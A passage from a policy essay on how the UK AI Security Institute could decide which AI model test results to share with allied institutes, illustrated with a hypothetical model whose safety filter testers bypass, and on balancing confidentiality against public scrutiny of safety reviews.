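| Decide case by case ("gray area") | Early research, forecasts, detailed test methods, test results after a model's release |
| Withhold from the network ("high trust") | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, companies' technical secrets, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers |

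Suppose AISI finds, four weeks before release, that skilled testers can get past Heron's filter in six hours. This result reveals a weakness in an unreleased product, so the answer to the first question is yes, and AISI withholds the result from the network.

After the developer has fixed the flaw and released Heron, the result moves into the case-by-case category. AISI could now safely share that testers needed six hours and that the developer fixed the flaw. The exact method might still work on other models, so the answer to the second question would remain yes and AISI should withhold the method. AISI could have shared its definition of a successful attack from the start. It therefore needs to divide a finding into parts and set a date to reconsider each one. Thurnherr similarly recommends that future research break the broad categories into smaller ones.

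The two questions are mostly about the harm that sharing could do, so an institute can overlook the harm from staying silent. If Canadian hospitals were already trying an early version of Heron, withholding the result for four weeks could leave them exposed. AISI should also ask who could be hurt in the time before it next reconsiders the decision.

Thurnherr warns that the right way to protect and share information may change, because an institute that depends on companies' goodwill has more reason to keep their secrets than one that can legally demand access. Thurnherr also notes that institutes that share too much may all adopt the same methods and miss the same problems.

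The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each institute had an independent 2% chance of leaking a document (a figure invented for illustration), the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% when two institutes shared it and 18% when all ten members of the network did. This is why an institute might tell one ally something it wouldn't tell the whole network.

Britain and Canada have an arrangement of this kind. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published on 13 October, promises better information sharing, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The two governments will also hold regular exchanges on AI capabilities, risks and test methods, work together on standards, and explore staff exchanges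 and coordinated testing.

This largely fits Thurnherr's framework. Standards fall in the first category and detailed test methods in the second, and allies have a way to share some of the third. But the announcement doesn't specify what the two countries will withhold, or whether one country needs a developer's consent before passing that developer's information to the other. If AISI wanted to warn Canada about Heron before its release, the developer's lawyers would ask about both points first. The American government might also object if the developer were American, since in September it asked companies to delay AISI's own access to new models.

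Intelligence channels reduce the risk of leaks but can exclude the people who most need the information. For example, a Canadian specialist without clearance might be unable to read AISI's warning about a flaw they could help fix. Coordinated testing avoids some of this difficulty because each institute sees the results itself. AISI reported in July that it had worked this way with its American counterpart and published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of the AI model Kimi K3.

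### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Confidentiality encourages developers to share information, but it also makes poor reviews harder to detect. If AISI accepts Heron's safety case after reading confidential evidence, outsiders can't easily tell whether the review was careful or lenient. Readers of METR's private review had the same difficulty because Anthropic redacted parts of the report.

Secrecy can also make it hard to count incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that several companies had publicly disclosed the same problem in one of Irregular's test environments. The first customer disclosed it on 30 July, and Irregular waited for all the relevant customers to comment before publishing its own report. Waiting respected the customers' processes, but until the report came out, the public could easily have mistaken one problem for several.

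AISI and Anthropic handled the Mythos 5 incident more openly. On 23 October they published separate analyses of the model's behaviour, and readers could compare their accounts. Both had reputations to protect, so a claim they agree on could still be wrong, but a disagreement would have given outsiders something to investigate.

Without revealing secrets, a government can publish facts about a review such as how many days reviewers had, how many requests the developer refused and whether any reviewer disagreed with the conclusion. Readers could tell from these facts whether the review was rushed, but not whether the reviewers interpreted the evidence correctly. The government can release more as confidential passages reach their expiry dates.

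That requires someone outside the review team to read the secret evidence. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee is a useful model, because its members can examine classified material and report publicly. A similar committee for AI would need its own technical advisers, since few MPs could judge a safety case alone. It would also need protection from political interference. The Prime Minister can require the existing committee to remove sensitive material from its reports, and a government that had promoted Heron might be tempted to remove embarrassing material too.

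A developer can reasonably insist that AISI keep Heron's training method secret. It has a much weaker claim to keep secret whether AISI accepted the safety case, because the public bears part of the risk that the case is wrong.
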